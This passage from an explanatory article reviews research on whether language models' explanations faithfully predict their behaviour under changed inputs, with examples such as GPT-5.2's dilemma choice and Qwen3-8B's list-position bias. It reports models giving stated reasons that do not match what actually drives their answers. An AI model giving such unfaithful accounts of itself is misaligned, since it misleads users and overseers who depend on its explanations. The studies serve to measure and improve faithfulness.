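Explanations helped on average, but for between 5% and 15% of them, depending on the model, all five predictors got the changed case wrong. In one dilemma, a self-driving car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A reader who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would continue again. Explanations were least useful for moral dilemmas like this one, with a normalised gain of 0.06, and most useful for diabetes, with 0.428.

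Some wrong predictions are unavoidable because a model's answers can vary between runs, and *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that tests should allow for this. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* ran two models repeatedly to estimate how well a predictor would do if it always knew the model's most likely answer. The normalised gain was 0.356 out of a possible 0.778 for Qwen3-32B, and 0.349 out of a possible 0.910 for Gemma 3 27B. Randomness therefore explains less than half of each model's shortfall from a perfect score of 1.

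### Explaining surprising behaviour

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, published in August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues used behaviour found in real conversations and got a less encouraging result. They ran each model on thousands of prompts and had another language model look for unexpected responses, then edit the prompts and rerun them to find out what had caused the behaviour.

For example, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain some code containing the function randomNum(max, min). Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the parameters were named "a" and "b" instead of "max" and "min". Renaming the parameters doesn't change what the function does, so the original names had caused the mistake.

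Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether an edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. Five predictors, ranging from a small Gemma model to Claude Opus 4.8, answered with and without an explanation from the model that had shown the behaviour. Explanations from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B did not improve their predictions.

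The researchers then trained both models on explanations from their investigations. The new explanations helped the weakest predictors, which have little else to rely on, but made the strongest ones less accurate. The explanations contained confident, specific claims about which edits would matter, and many were wrong. A strong predictor can often work out the right answer from the conversation, so it loses accuracy if it believes the explanation instead.

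Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the positive one because the tasks differ. In the medical and employment cases, a model chose between two answers using a short list of features, while their own cases involved odd behaviour or mistakes in open-ended conversations.

This is plausible, and the cases differ in at least two ways. First, a patient's file lists the possible causes of the model's answer, and each test changes one or two of them, so an explanation that identifies the right ones will help people predict the new answer. A long conversation has no such list, and the cause may be something as minor as a parameter name. Second, the researchers looked for conversations in which the model behaved unexpectedly, so ordinary reasons were likely to be wrong. A model judging a typical patient probably relies on much the same features as a textbook, so a textbook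 explanation will predict its answers. This would also explain why other models' explanations were nearly as useful as its own.

But the studies also differ in what the predictor knew at the start. In the medical cases, it initially saw only the model's answer, while in the conversations it saw the whole response, which could already contain much of what an explanation would add. Model weakness is a less likely cause, since even the smallest Qwen 3 model had produced a gain on the medical and employment cases. To isolate the effect of surprise, researchers could keep the short lists of features and test only cases where a model's answer differs from what its predictors expect.

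In one of Karvonen and colleagues' examples, a user gave Qwen3-8B a list of 14 television shows and asked for a story about two of them. The model's chain of thought described *Phineas and Ferb* as a good choice because it had been a big hit. The model chose the show in all 30 responses when it was first on the list, but in only 4 of 30 when it was last. Someone who believed the stated reason would not have expected the show's position on the list to affect the choice.

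Karvonen and colleagues gave predictors access to three tools that read a model's internal states, including one that describes those states in words, but none improved the predictors' accuracy. The tools often identified both the feature that the edit would change and the resulting behaviour, but rarely connected them. For example, knowing that a model has represented a parameter's name isn't enough to tell whether the name caused its mistake. When an edit did change the behaviour, the verbal descriptions explicitly stated the connection in 0.6% of cases.

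### Training models to give predictive explanations

Since researchers can score explanations automatically by how well they support predictions, they can also train models to improve the score. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this in five steps:

1. They paired each question with a changed version. Some pairs differed only in a cue such as a professor's opinion, as in a hint test, and others were related questions that a language model had written.
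2. The model being trained answered both questions, reasoning before each answer.
3. A predictor read the reasoning for the original question and predicted the answer to the changed one. The reasoning counted as faithful if the prediction was correct.
4. When it failed, the model tried up to ten times to rewrite its reasoning so that the predictor succeeded, for instance by stating that the cue had influenced its answer.
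5. Training made the successful reasoning more likely and the failed reasoning less likely. Each example's weight depended on whether the reasoning had made the prediction better or worse than the answer alone did.

For the pairs with cues, the predictor had to detect when a cue had influenced the answer without raising false alarms. Hase and Potts scored it by

√(detection rate × (1 − false alarm rate)).

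A predictor that attributed every answer to the cue would score zero, because its detection rate and false alarm rate would both be 1. One that detected 80% of the influenced answers and wrongly flagged 20% of the others would score 0.8. Training raised the score by about 35 points out of 100, but raised accuracy on the related questions by only about 2 points.

The improvement also did not extend to cues against an answer, since all the training cues had supported one. This suggests that the models learned to disclose a familiar kind of influence rather than becoming better in general at stating what had influenced them. A cue gives the model one obvious thing to mention, whereas the answer to a related question might depend on any part of its reasoning. Hase and Potts also point out that a trained model may still defer to the professor, since the training rewards it for saying that it did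 so and not for ignoring him.

Karvonen and colleagues had more success when they trained models to answer direct questions about their own behaviour, such as whether renaming the parameters would have changed the response. Both Qwen models improved on new conversations and on hint tests they had not trained on, and came close to Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the same conversations. In another experiment, with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, each model learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other learned to predict its own. This gave no sign that the models had privileged access to their own behaviour, but the predictions are just as useful without it. If this approach extends to other systems, Lucie may learn more by asking whether a different postcode would have changed the decision than by asking why the bank refused her.

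Another approach adapts the explanation to its reader. Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication*, trained one network, the speaker, to describe an image so that another, the listener, could tell how an image classifier had labelled it. The listener saw only the description. The descriptions consisted of simple claims, such as whether a chest X-ray shows fluid in the lungs. To train the speaker, the researchers ranked its candidate descriptions by

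fidelity + α × P(the listener identifies the label),

where fidelity measures how many of the claims are true of the image and α sets how much the listener's success counts. The listener can have the preferences of a doctor or a patient, so the same image may get different descriptions. The researchers also tested the method on people, who identified the classifier's labels more accurately with the adapted descriptions.

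Under this formula, a description with a false claim can score higher than one that is entirely true. Suppose α = 1. One description makes four true claims and gives the listener a 50% chance of identifying the label, so it scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Another makes three true claims and one false one but gives the listener a 90% chance, so it scores 0.75 + 0.9 = 1.65. A small enough α would reverse the order. False but useful letters posed the same problem, and making truth a minimum requirement would solve it here too.

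Fidelity in this formula means truth about the image, so a description can contain only true claims and still misrepresent the classifier. Suppose the classifier detects lung disease by recognising a hospital's mark in the corner of the X-ray. The speaker receives the classifier's internal representation of the image, so it can infer which label the classifier will give and select true medical findings that point to it. The listener would guess the label correctly and still know nothing about the mark. Teneggi and colleagues measured whether readers could identify the label of the image described, so their test would not expose this problem. Asking readers what the classifier would do with the mark removed would expose it.

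Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a more general training objective called self-consistency. Most training scores each response separately. They would also score sets of related responses with a function φ that is higher when the responses agree with each other, and maximise

ordinary training objective + λ × average φ,

where λ sets the importance of consistency. For explanations, φ compares what a model says about its behaviour with what it does.

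Suppose the bank writes to all 100 applicants that a longer history alone would have got them approved. Let φ be 0 when the system approves the changed application and −1 when it declines it. The average φ is −0.8, because the system would still decline 80 of them. If the letters named the postcode instead, the average would rise to −0.4. The bank could also raise it to 0 by keeping the original letters and changing the system to approve everyone with a longer history. Pres and colleagues include both kinds of change in their proposal. They call changing the explanation self-description and changing the system self-alignment.

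If an applicant wants to know why the bank has already refused her, only changing the letter will help. Changing the system would make the letter true for future applicants, but the bank might then lend to people who can't repay. A system could also easily be consistent but useless, by declining everyone and telling them that nothing would have helped. Pres and colleagues keep the ordinary training objective to prevent such trivial solutions.

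### Right predictions from a false story

People could score perfectly on a prediction test without knowing what produced the system's answers. For example, a reader unaware that the skip-step model's answers don't depend on its written working can still predict those answers on ordinary problems.

The same can happen with Lucie's bank. Suppose a letter says "because someone at your address has defaulted on a loan", which is false and is information the system has no access to. A reader will expect a different postcode to help, since it means a different address, but won't expect a longer history to help. She will correctly predict the outcome of 140 of the 200 changed applications, the same as if the letter had named the postcode. The test can distinguish the two explanations only if the bank tries a change for which they lead to different predictions, such as another address within the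 same postcode. A reader who believes the explanation about the default will expect approval, but the system will decline. More varied tests are more likely to expose a false explanation, but researchers have to think of the changes that would do so.

A low score is equally ambiguous. Chen and colleagues note that a complete list of a model's weights would be perfectly faithful, yet nobody could use it to predict anything. A short, accurate explanation may also score zero if the reader already knew its content. A cardiologist can probably predict most of a system's diagnoses from medical knowledge, so an explanation that repeats that knowledge won't improve her predictions, though it might greatly improve a patient's.

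Comparing an explanation with another model's explanation of the same answer helps separate knowledge of the system from knowledge of the subject. Researchers have done this with language models as the predictors, but the comparison is more necessary in studies with people. If Hong and Roth's volunteers had become just as confident after reading another model's reasons, their confidence would have come from the quality of the argument rather than from anything they had learned about GPT-4.
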